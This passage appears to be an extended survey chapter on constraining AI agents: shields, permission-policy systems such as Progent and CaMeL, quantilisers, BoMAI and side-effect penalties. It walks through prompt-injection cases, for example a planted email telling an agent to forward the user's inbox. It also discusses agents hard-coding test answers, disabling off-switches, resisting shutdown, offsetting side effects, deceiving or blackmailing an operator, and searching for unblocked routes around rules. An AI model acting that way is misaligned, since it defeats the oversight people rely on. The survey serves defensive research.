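The algorithm now treats the run as a game against surroundings that may do the worst thing the model allows. A state is safe, in the definition that *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) uses, if the controller has a strategy that keeps the run in safe states whatever the environment does. To find these states, start with W₀, which contains every state except Broken, and keep removing states that offer no reliable way to stay inside the set:

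Wₖ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wₖ : for some action a, every possible result of a in s lies in Wₖ}

The first pass keeps Draft, because the agent can always edit, and also keeps Approved. It removes Queued, because the bank might pay before the recall or the approval arrives. The second pass removes nothing, so the final set W contains Draft and Approved. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in W. In Draft, the agent may therefore edit the file or ask for approval, but not upload.

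The bank breaks the rule, perhaps a day after the upload, so a filter that tested only whether the current action breaks the rule would have let the upload through. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this with a car that must brake long before it reaches a cliff. In their hot-water tank example, the valve that fills the tank must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, so the shield forbids opening it when the 100-litre tank holds more than 93 litres. The computer built the shield from a game with 602 states in under a second.

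### What a shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never breaks the rule, provided that its environment behaves as the model allows. The shield always leaves the agent at least one permitted action. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, a violation could follow no matter what the agent did next.

If the bank can also collect files from a shared folder without an upload, the model is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. A gatekeeper that requires a proof for each output has the same weakness. But a shield can use a much cruder model, because it needs only the facts relevant to one rule, which here don't include payroll tax. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the situation.

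A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can wait for the agent to choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. With replacement, the agent doesn't need to know that the shield exists. But if training credits the agent's unsafe choice with the reward that the safe replacement earned, the agent has no reason to stop making that choice, and the company can never safely switch the shield off.

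In a simulation of a car learning to drive around a block, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In a submarine video game, the shield prevented violations without affecting the score. These were small simulated environments with rules about walls, bombs and oxygen, and most of the modelling was easy.

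### Limits on the average

*Constrained reinforcement learning* handles limits differently. Each step has a reward R and also a cost C, and the system looks for the policy that will

maximise E[ΣR] subject to E[ΣC] ≤ d

where d is the permitted average total cost. A system with several limits has a separate cost and bound for each, as Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a design for enforcing regulations on agents, explains.

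Let C count unapproved payments, and let d be 0.01 a month. The limit then allows policies that a shield does not. One example is a policy that makes one unapproved payment every hundred months. Another is a policy that makes a hundred unapproved payments in one month out of 10,000 and none in the rest.

Fixed penalties are weaker still, because a large enough gain outweighs them. Besanson concludes that finite penalties don't generally replace hard limits at run time. In one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe moves also earned less reward than the shielded one.

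Limits on averages are still useful when certainty is impossible. Suppose even an approved upload has a one-in-a-million chance of sending the wages to the wrong account. A shield for "never pay the wrong account" would have to block every upload, so nobody would get paid. A constrained learner could still upload the wages, because a limit on the average can allow for a small risk.

### Permission languages for agents

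A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, which have a name and arguments, such as send_payment(recipient, amount). A program can check a call against a rule without interpreting the agent's reasoning. Most of these programs check the proposed call, sometimes together with what came before it. They don't compute which states are safe, because nobody has a usable model of email and the web.

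*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules that software enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. The software can also stop the agent, carry out a different action or tell the model to reconsider.

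Other systems mainly address *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that current language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from other text.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, limit the damage with a policy of "allow" and "forbid" rules. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. Because the right permissions depend on the task, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

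A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An automatic solver for logical formulas checks this. Any change that would allow even one new call needs approval.

In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks listed in an email. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy has to expand, with approval, to allow reading messages and posting to Slack. Once the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts only to that name. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule in the policy permits sending email, so the software blocks the call, and the agent still finishes the summary.

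| System and test | Without the rules | With the rules | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot, ten kinds of hazard | Up to 78.57% of dangerous tasks carried out, depending on the hazard | 0% | Completion of safe tasks falls from 58.62% to 54.26% |
| AgentSpec, eight driving scenarios | The car breaks a traffic law or gets stuck | None of these failures | Not measured separately |
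| Progent, AgentDojo (banking, chat, travel and office tasks) | 39.9% of attacks succeed | 1.0% | About as many completed |
| Progent, ASB (ten kinds of agent) | 70.3% of attacks succeed | 3.9% | About as many completed |

AgentSpec also stopped more than 90% of the risky programs that a coding agent tried to run. Checking a rule took about 3 milliseconds, while the agent's tasks took 25 seconds on average, so the delay is negligible unless a rule requires a person's decision.

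Wang and colleagues wrote the robot's rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test, so the zeros are less impressive than they look. Shi and colleagues' test was harder in one respect, because they approved every expansion of the policy automatically, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed review. Syed and colleagues warn against comparing defences that act at different points in an agent, so the table isn't a ranking.

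### Tracking where data comes from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) splits an agent's work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe this design in *CaMeLoT*, which extends it. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. The other reads emails and web pages but can't call any tools. If the plan is to take an account number from an employee's email and update the payroll record, a malicious email can change the number the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the plan.

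A wrong account number could still do harm, so CaMeL labels every value with its origin and who may read it. Before each call, a small program checks the labels and allows or refuses it. For instance, the program might allow the update only if the account number came from a trusted source.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping task performance comparable, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and says it should shrink as models get better at writing plans. Shi and colleagues criticize CaMeL for that loss and for requiring the agent to be rebuilt around it.

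Nikolaou and colleagues measured the loss on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. CaMeL completed 49 of them. Another 22 failed because the plan was wrong, but CaMeL and CaMeLoT both blocked 17 legitimate tasks. In the payroll case, for example, honest employees also send new bank details by email, so a rule against untrusted account numbers blocks them as well as thieves. A stronger model would write better plans, but the email would still be untrusted.

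### Permitted actions that add up to a forbidden result

A rule about tool calls is applied only when the agent makes a call. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a salary spreadsheet might introduce an error, and a pension provider might import the spreadsheet three weeks later. By the time the error reaches the pension accounts, it is too late for the rule to block the edit. A shield could account for this in advance, but only if somebody had included the pension provider in its model.

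Calls that are each permitted can also break a rule in combination. An agent may need to read salaries and post on the company chat, but it must not post the salaries there. Separate rules for the two tools allow both steps. CaMeL can prevent this leak because it attaches a list of permitted readers to the salary data. Similarly, a spending limit needs a running total, and an agent that delegates work needs a rule that no sub-agent may hold a permission its parent lacks. Barke and Murali include both rules in their collection of useful specifications.

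CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a model with finitely many states and tests it against temporal rules. If the plan breaks a rule, the software returns the sequence of steps that broke it, and the planning model tries again. This check can also enforce some rules that a monitor can't enforce by halting a run, such as "if the agent opens an incident ticket, it eventually resolves the ticket or passes it on". A plan that lacks the later step is rejected before it runs. But the check shows only that the plan calls the tool that resolves the ticket, and the incident itself may continue.

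Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts and, for each rule, a faulty plan that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven violations and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result illustrates the difference between the systems but doesn't measure how often it matters. CaMeLoT could reproduce only 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo, because the other six depend on facts that are unknown until the agent runs, such as who has access to a shared file. It therefore runs alongside CaMeL.

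All of these additions cover only combinations that somebody anticipated. Progent guarantees that the set of permitted calls can't grow without approval, but the calls in the set can still be harmful. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on what the agent writes to its user, and attacks that need no extra permission, such as text that steers an agent towards the attacker's product when several products would meet the user's request.

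The test results are even weaker evidence about an agent that is itself looking for a permitted route to a forbidden result. AgentDojo and ASB test whether an agent falls for text planted by an outside attacker, so a 1% success rate for planted text doesn't show how often an agent would get past its own rules. An agent with a strong reason to do so could try many routes and learn from each refusal, which is the situation that Arbital's argument about nearest unblocked strategies describes.

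### Who writes the policy?

Besanson simulated a purchasing agent 50 times and found no violations of hard limits as long as the program recognised every forbidden action correctly. When Besanson added recognition errors or let the enforcement fail some of the time, the remaining violations rose with the size of those errors. The simulation shows that the mechanism works as designed but can't be better than its rules. If a rule misses a kind of harmful action, the agent can take that action while the company's records still show full compliance.

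Writing rules by hand is slow and error-prone, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out in a critique of Progent, so people increasingly have language models write them. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules. On unseen cases, the rules caught 87.26% of risky programs, and they prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios.

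Some of o1's rules were too narrow. The rules for code recognised sensitive files that resembled the examples in the prompt but missed others, and a speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. When told to prevent harm from spilled liquids, o1 banned the robot from pouring anything, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. For the car, o1 ordered a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the human-written rule adjusted the car's following distance.

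According to the critique of Progent, a model that updates the policy while reading untrusted text may also be manipulated into loosening it. The solver detects every loosening, but someone must then decide whether to approve it, and Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue among the problems of systems that depend on human sign-off.

CaMeLoT gives the model less freedom in turning a user's request into rules. The model fills in standard forms such as "b is allowed only after a", and ordinary code rejects any form that names an unknown tool and translates the rest into logic. This prevents malformed rules, but a well-formed rule can still fail to match what the user wanted.

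### Blocking whatever nobody has permitted

Supporters of these systems reply that most of the gaps come from permissions that are too wide, and that the software should block everything the policy doesn't list, as Barke and Murali suggested for their email agent. One of CaMeLoT's standard forms expresses this in a line. If A is the set of tools with side effects that the task needs, then

□¬(call to any side-effect tool outside A)

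This is a scope that a program can enforce. An agent that can't send email can't leak salaries by email, even if planted text or its own reasoning leads it to try.

The evidence supports the reply, as long as the permissions are precise. Progent's first policy, which the model wrote from the user's request alone and never updated, cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9% to 2.5%. An older defence that could only remove whole tools let more attacks through and made the agent fail more ordinary tasks. If the agent needs to send one email, that defence must allow all email or none, whereas Progent can allow email to one address only.

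The drawback is that people often don't know which permissions a task will need. The user in Progent's example couldn't have listed the Slack tools in advance, because the need for them appeared only in the email. A policy that couldn't be expanded would have stopped the agent there. If the policy can be expanded, somebody has to judge each request for more permissions, and a legitimate request can look exactly like one that an attacker prompted. Shi and colleagues found that most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and they doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

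For the payroll repair, a short list of permitted actions is easy to write: read the code, edit the payroll source files and run the tests. It rules out the copied password, the rented servers and the edited tests. It also rules out the good plan to replace the faulty library, but little else of value. It still allows plan 4, because an honest repair and a set of hard-coded answers are both edits to the payroll source files. The software receives the same call with the same permission in both cases, and only the text inside the call differs.

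## Can a system be made to pursue less?

Rules about permitted actions don't change a system's goal, so some researchers have tried to limit the goal itself or the effort that goes into reaching it. An agent that aims for an adequate result and then stops gains less from exploiting gaps in its rules.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described one way to make a system pursue less, which he called "domesticity". Designers would give the system final goals that keep its ambitions and activities small, so they wouldn't have to specify everything people value. But they would have to define "small", which researchers have tried to do in terms of the task, the effort, the time and the effect on the world.

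### Tasks that end

Yudkowsky's version is *task-directed AGI*. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system with roughly the range of abilities people have. A task-directed AGI carries out a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie" and contrasts it with a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own.

A genie can ask its user questions before and during a task, and it needs only enough ability for that task. Its designers also have less to specify, because a safe way of curing cancer is easier to describe than everything people value. According to Arbital, these advantages would probably reduce the problem only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Arbital also warns of a moral hazard, since a genie tempts its users for as long as they have it.

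Christiano thinks that building a genie instead of a sovereign adds little safety and has a serious drawback. If people have to make every medium-term and long-term decision, they will soon be unable to keep up, especially when those decisions depend on advice from other AI systems that also need human decisions. Yudkowsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a sovereign is much harder to build safely than a genie. Companies have since built agents that mostly carry out orders, so it now matters more whether an agent keeps each task limited while carrying it out.

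Designers could also limit the system's abilities. Yudkowsky, in *Limited AGI*, argues that it is better not to run a dangerous search than to rely on it returning the right answer. But general systems don't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers can't simply weaken one. Greater ability also helps with most tasks, so the system may have a reason to undo the limit.

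### The million paperclips

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a limited part of the world, for a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, and Bostrom pointed out that even "make exactly one million paperclips" may not be one. The reason is the *over-verification problem*: the system's sensors or memory might be faulty, so counting the paperclips again or building more equipment to count them always makes success slightly more certain.

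Suppose the payroll agent sees a report that all the tests pass, with a one-in-a-million chance that the report is wrong. Renting 500 servers to repeat the tests would reduce that chance to one in a billion. If nothing else counts in the agent's score, renting the servers scores higher than stopping, even though the improvement is tiny.

A deadline helps because the agent has no reason to keep checking its work afterwards. But it only limits how long the agent works, and a fast agent can do a lot in that time. In Arbital's example, a broomstick that has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock can keep adding water until one.

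People eventually stop checking things because they need the time and money for something else. Designers can give an agent a similar reason to stop by subtracting from its score for effort. If passing the tests adds 1 to the score and each hour of server time subtracts 0.0001, the agent stops when another hour would raise its chance of passing by less than 0.0001. This works only for resources that the score penalizes. An hour on a stolen account would not lower the score unless somebody had thought to include a penalty for it.

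A recurring goal, such as running the payroll every month, may also discourage extreme checking. An agent that took over the company's servers to recount this month's payslips would risk being stopped before next month's run, and that risk is surely larger than the chance that a miscount remains after a thousand checks. But the same reasoning gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off.

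Arbital's own answer is a threshold. The agent accepts any plan π with

E[U | π] ≥ 0.95

where U is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full and 0 otherwise. A plan with a 96% chance of success is now acceptable, and the agent gains nothing by raising that to 99%. This is a fully satisfiable specification of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. The trouble is that flooding the whole workshop also passes the threshold.

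### When good enough includes a maximiser

Researchers call an agent that accepts any good enough option a *satisficer*, and one that always picks the best option a *maximiser*. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that the first may turn itself into the second. If U is the score and E its expected value, then usually

E[U | a maximiser of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists]

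because the maximiser always takes the decision with the higher expected score and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. A satisficer that can rewrite its own program may therefore find that becoming a maximiser is the easiest way to reach its target.

A commenter on the post gives an example in which Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can accept nine or turn them down and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would get ten if she won, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser to meet her target.

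Another commenter objects that Sally could choose her whole strategy before the toss and plan to refuse the nine. She then has no need to rewrite herself, but in this game she acts exactly as a maximiser would. A better objection is that many satisficers are already above their target and have nothing to gain by changing, so Armstrong's title is too strong. Arbital's *Mild optimization* makes the weaker claim that a satisficer may be just as content to build a maximiser as another satisficer, which is harder to answer.

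This matters even if the agent doesn't rewrite itself. A payroll agent with a 95% threshold might write a short script that tries one edit after another until the tests pass, and leave it running. The script is easy to write and meets the threshold, but it will hard-code the answers if that is the first edit to pass the tests.

A threshold on the average also permits gambles that will almost certainly fail. An agent required to average at least nine paperclips could accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ and otherwise making none, because the average is ten. Designers can prevent this by giving no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. But if the agent maximises the average of that capped score, the over-verification problem returns.

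### Sampling from what people already do

A threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent should choose. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*, which makes this choice at random. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the danger, a system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash.

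A quantiliser needs a distribution of actions that people already trust. Suppose the payroll company has records of 1,000 repairs by its own programmers and treats them as equally likely. The quantiliser ranks the repairs by expected score, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 100, so each of those has a 1/100 chance of being picked, ten times its original chance of 1/1,000.

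Now suppose that one of the 1,000 repairs would wipe the payroll database, and give that a cost of 1. The average cost of a repair is then 0.001. In the worst case the bad repair ranks in the top 100, and the quantiliser picks it with probability 0.01. A maximiser would pick it for certain if it ranked first.

The general proof takes two lines. If γ(a) is the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. For any cost c that is never negative,

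E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a) = E_γ[c]/q

With an average cost of 0.001 and q = 0.1, the bound is 0.01. The quantiliser's great attraction is that nobody has to know which actions are costly or why. The post *when to use quantilization* gives the intuition that people who write a goal may forget some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. If the omitted effects can only make things worse, the quantiliser's guarantee is the best available.

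The quantiliser also addresses Armstrong's objection. Payroll programmers don't normally build a maximiser when a test fails, so that action has almost no probability in the trusted distribution, and a quantiliser can raise that probability at most tenfold. Arbital presents this as the main advantage of quantilising, though it calls the approach a "weird idea" that might be a step forward.

The guarantee is weaker if the trusted distribution is worse than people think. If 5% of the recorded repairs hard-code the answers, and those repairs pass the tests most reliably, they make up half of the top 10%. Rare disasters are a particular problem because the records may not contain any. A thousand repairs without a disaster is compatible with a true rate of one in 500.

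The bound also depends on how the agent divides its work. Suppose a disaster requires five particular steps in a row, and the agent quantilises each step separately with q = 0.1. Each step can become ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely. Quantilising complete plans avoids this, but it requires a trusted distribution of complete plans, which is harder to get for a month of work than for a single edit.

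Human actions may also be safe partly because only a few people take them at once. One trader who sells a million shares in a minute does limited harm, but 10,000 copies of an agent doing the same could crash the market. The trusted distribution comes from cases where a few people acted, while the company would be running many copies of the agent.

A quantiliser suits work that people already do fairly well and safely, but is little help with problems that nobody has solved. If only one programmer in a million would find the right repair, the agent needs a q of about one in a million to have a good chance of choosing it, and the bound on harm then becomes a million times the trusted average.

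### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) keeps the maximiser but shortens the period it plans for. Its design, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI can only print text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0.

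BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m

where these are the rewards of the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of those rewards. Taking over a bank, or the building's power supply, would therefore come too late to raise its score. This is meant as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, because power outside the room has no use for BoMAI's goal.

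To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor control a whole episode. It does this more often when the expected gain in information is large, and the probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They expect it to do far better, since no person learns everything they could from what they observe.

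Cohen and colleagues identify a gap in their own argument about the room. BoMAI has to learn how the world works, and two world models can fit its experience equally well. In one, its reward is the number that the operator types. In the other, its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains, even if somebody changes it after the episode. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, no evidence separates the two models. But under the second, BoMAI would have a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside the room that later alters the cell.

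Cohen and colleagues respond by making BoMAI favour world models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, needing three more cells reduces a model's starting weight to a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take extra memory, so a small enough β should rule out the dangerous models.

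They call a world model *benign* if the rewards it predicts don't depend on any outside event that the agent's actions in that episode bring about. Their safety theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode on, every world model BoMAI uses is benign) = 1

The theorem about BoMAI rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers, which in effect requires it to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues admit that this makes it "wildly intractable", so nobody can build it as described. The second is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, they observe that among the better programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the environment. This gives the general idea some support but doesn't test the models that the theorem has to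 exclude.

The theorem also covers only what happens eventually, so it permits any number of dangerous episodes before then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, long before it had learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible for a system that starts with no knowledge, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about the outside world before anyone gives it a task.

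BoMAI is rewarded for giving the operator a convincing answer, which will be a correct one only if the operator can tell the difference. In the payroll case it could still hard-code the expected results if that impressed the operator. It would gain nothing by hiding a back door in the repaired program, but it wouldn't lose reward for putting one there by accident. Cohen and colleagues also consider blackmail, and reply that an operator who received a threat could ignore it after leaving the room. They think mere deception is tolerable because people can find the faults and try again. Whether that is so depends on what the operator does with the answer, since some faults come to light only after somebody has acted on it.

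### Paying for side effects

Other designs let the agent act in the world but subtract points for changing it. Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that this approach concerns the "do nothing else" part of an order. Listing every side effect to avoid would be as hard as writing a complete contract, so these researchers look for a general measure of how much an agent has changed the world.

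Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent the score

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ sets how much the penalty counts. They want u to have an upper limit that is fairly easy to get close to, so that no amount of success can make up for a huge impact.

Their R compares the world with one in which nobody switched the AI system on. Every action moves some atoms, so comparing everything would be useless. They suggest choosing millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and comparing how likely their values are in the two worlds. A system that took over the world would almost certainly disturb some of them. Unpredictable effects mostly cancel out. If the system makes a voter's breakfast, and the choice of apricots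 changes that voter's mind and swings an election, the impact still counts as low because nobody could have foreseen it.

Choosing a value for μ is difficult. A very high value makes the agent do nothing, so one might lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe value, because even the news that the AI system had done something could change economic policy or the future of AI research.

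One suggestion is therefore to exempt some effects from the penalty on large impacts. In one design, two AI systems aim a laser at an asteroid that is heading for Earth. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each acts as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so neither system counts its own answer as a large impact. Together, their answers let the laser hit the asteroid. The design fails if the two systems can observe each other.

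### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested penalties of this kind in small simulated worlds. At every step the agent gets its ordinary reward minus β times the distance between the present state and a *baseline* state. The weight β plays the same role as μ. The penalty outweighs the gain from breaking a vase to save a few steps, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

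A simple measure of distance asks whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. It has a serious fault, because breaking one vase already makes a return impossible, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues instead use *relative reachability*, the average loss of access to all possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, N is the number of states, and R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. A refined version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.

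Suppose an archive holds three files that the agent can delete but never restore. Each file is either there or gone, so there are eight possible states, and the agent can reach all eight from the full archive. After it deletes one file, it can no longer reach four of them, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After it deletes all three, it can reach only the empty archive, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The simple measure gives 1 in both cases.

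Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a related measure called *attainable utility preservation*. It tracks how much the agent's ability to achieve each of a set of arbitrary goals has changed. Unlike relative reachability, which normally penalises only losses, it also penalises gains. It would therefore penalise a payroll agent that collected extra passwords, because passwords make many other goals easier to achieve.

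The choice of baseline makes a large difference. These are the results for relative reachability, in the version that gives less credit for distant states:

| Baseline | The present is compared with | Fault in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It takes a sushi dish off a conveyor belt before a hungry person can eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It saves a vase from falling off a belt, collects the reward and puts the vase back |
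| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | None in the sushi, vase and box tests |

The agent interferes with the sushi because eating it can't be undone, and a penalty based on the starting state counts that change no matter who caused it. The agent puts the vase back when the penalty uses an inaction baseline, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues call this second fault *offsetting*. A payroll agent with the same baseline might correct an employee's pay and then cut somebody else's to keep the total wage bill where it would have been.

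In the third test, a box was in the agent's way. The shortest route pushed the box permanently into a corner, and a slightly longer one left it movable. Agents with no penalty or with the simple measure took the shortest route. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer route under all three baselines.

These results are a proof of concept. The penalty mattered most in the box test, since an agent without one already scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi test and 0.98 in the vase test. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β for each penalty in each test and kept the one that gave the best behaviour by their own standard. Somebody with a real agent would have to choose β without a perfect standard to judge by.

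### How the penalties go wrong

Stepwise inaction assumes that doing nothing is harmless. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but nobody has defined such a baseline in a way that works for every task.

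A penalty can also fail to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch. In a further test with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losing options disabled the switch to finish the task, while agents penalized for any change in their options left it alone. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing every change makes it harder for an agent to make improvements, which are often the reason people want the agent.

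The same problem affects more ambitious tasks. Arbital's *Low impact* describes a system that cures cancer and then keeps the number of deaths each year the same as before, because a fall in deaths would be a large side effect. If every consequence of the cure were exempt, the system could use a cancer-curing microbe that multiplied and ate every plant on Earth. To allow the fall in deaths but forbid the microbe, someone has to specify which consequences are good, and a general measure of impact was supposed to make that unnecessary.

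Several systems can also have a large combined effect when none of them measures its own effect as large. Suppose two AI systems share a task, and each would take over if the other stopped. Each measures its effect by comparison with a world in which it does nothing. Because the other system would do the work in that world, each measures almost no effect of its own. Similar reasoning lets the two laser systems hit the asteroid. Armstrong was the first to notice the problem.

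An agent that maximises a score containing a penalty works as hard to reduce the penalty as it does on the task. Arbital gives the example of a system that spreads across galaxies to keep everything there as it would have been. Arbital therefore recommends combining the limits, so that a system has a small goal, gets its impact fairly low and doesn't try hard to perfect either. This seems right, since a penalty with a small flaw does much less damage if nothing searches for the flaw. But the combination requires mild optimisation that stays mild, which Arbital treats as an open problem.

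### What carries over to language models

People use language models in a way similar to a quantiliser when they sample, for example, ten answers and keep the one with the highest score. An answer must be among the ten to be chosen, so its chance of being chosen is at most ten times its chance of appearing in a single sample. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has the same bound.

The trusted distribution is now the model itself, which people may not have good reason to trust. If a model cheats in 5% of its samples, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent samples cheats. If cheating samples score highest, choosing the highest-scoring sample raises the rate of cheating from 5% to 40%. The bound allows up to 50%, so it still holds but offers little reassurance.

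Developers also commonly penalise a model during training for moving away from the model they started with. The usual penalty takes the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become and averages it over the new model's answers. Limiting this average is weaker than limiting how much more likely each answer can become. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 has an average of about 2.3 and can raise the chance of a bad answer from 0.1% to at most 1%. Another model with the same average could raise it to about 43% if training favoured that answer strongly enough.

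Short horizons are easier to use than Cohen and colleagues' theorem suggests, because a developer can shorten the horizon in training without building a sealed room. Farquhar and colleagues did this with language models when they tested MONA in 2025. Unlike MONA, BoMAI has no overseer who approves steps for their later value, so it has no reason to make even useful preparations for anything beyond the current episode.

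Penalties on side effects are harder to transfer. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical for anything more complicated than their grids. They suggest comparing a smaller set of representative states and learning from people which of them matter most. They also used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. An agent that sends emails has no such simulator, because nobody can predict exactly what the recipients would have done without the emails.

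Arbital proposes a less ambitious use that needs neither a perfect measure nor the right weight. The system estimates the effects of its plan, sorts them by size and shows the largest to its operators before it acts. The payroll agent, for example, could list the files it will change, the money it will spend and the people it will contact. A rough measure is good enough as long as it doesn't miss anything large, because the operators decide which effects they want.

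## Do current AI agents stay within a scope stated in words?

A list of effects that operators have approved in advance is a scope, and most agents today receive theirs as text. The payroll company might write "repair the failing tests, change only the payroll source files, and ask before you spend money". In 2026 several organisations, two of them unintentionally, gathered evidence on how well such instructions work on their own.

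### What developers write down

The rule about an agreed scope of autonomy in OpenAI's Model Spec is part of a wider "chain of command". OpenAI wants its models to follow the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people might disagree with the result. The company's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. A model that did might decide that a forbidden step was worth taking for humanity's sake.

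Agents also get more specific instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a confirmation policy, which is written instructions for when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should think and behave. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but otherwise relies more on judgement than on rules. Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot, and are harder to talk a model out of. But rules don't cover every situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield made much the same point about written contracts.

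A model that uses judgement about its limits may decide that a limit doesn't apply to the case at hand. This happened repeatedly in 2026.

### Ten runs out of 122

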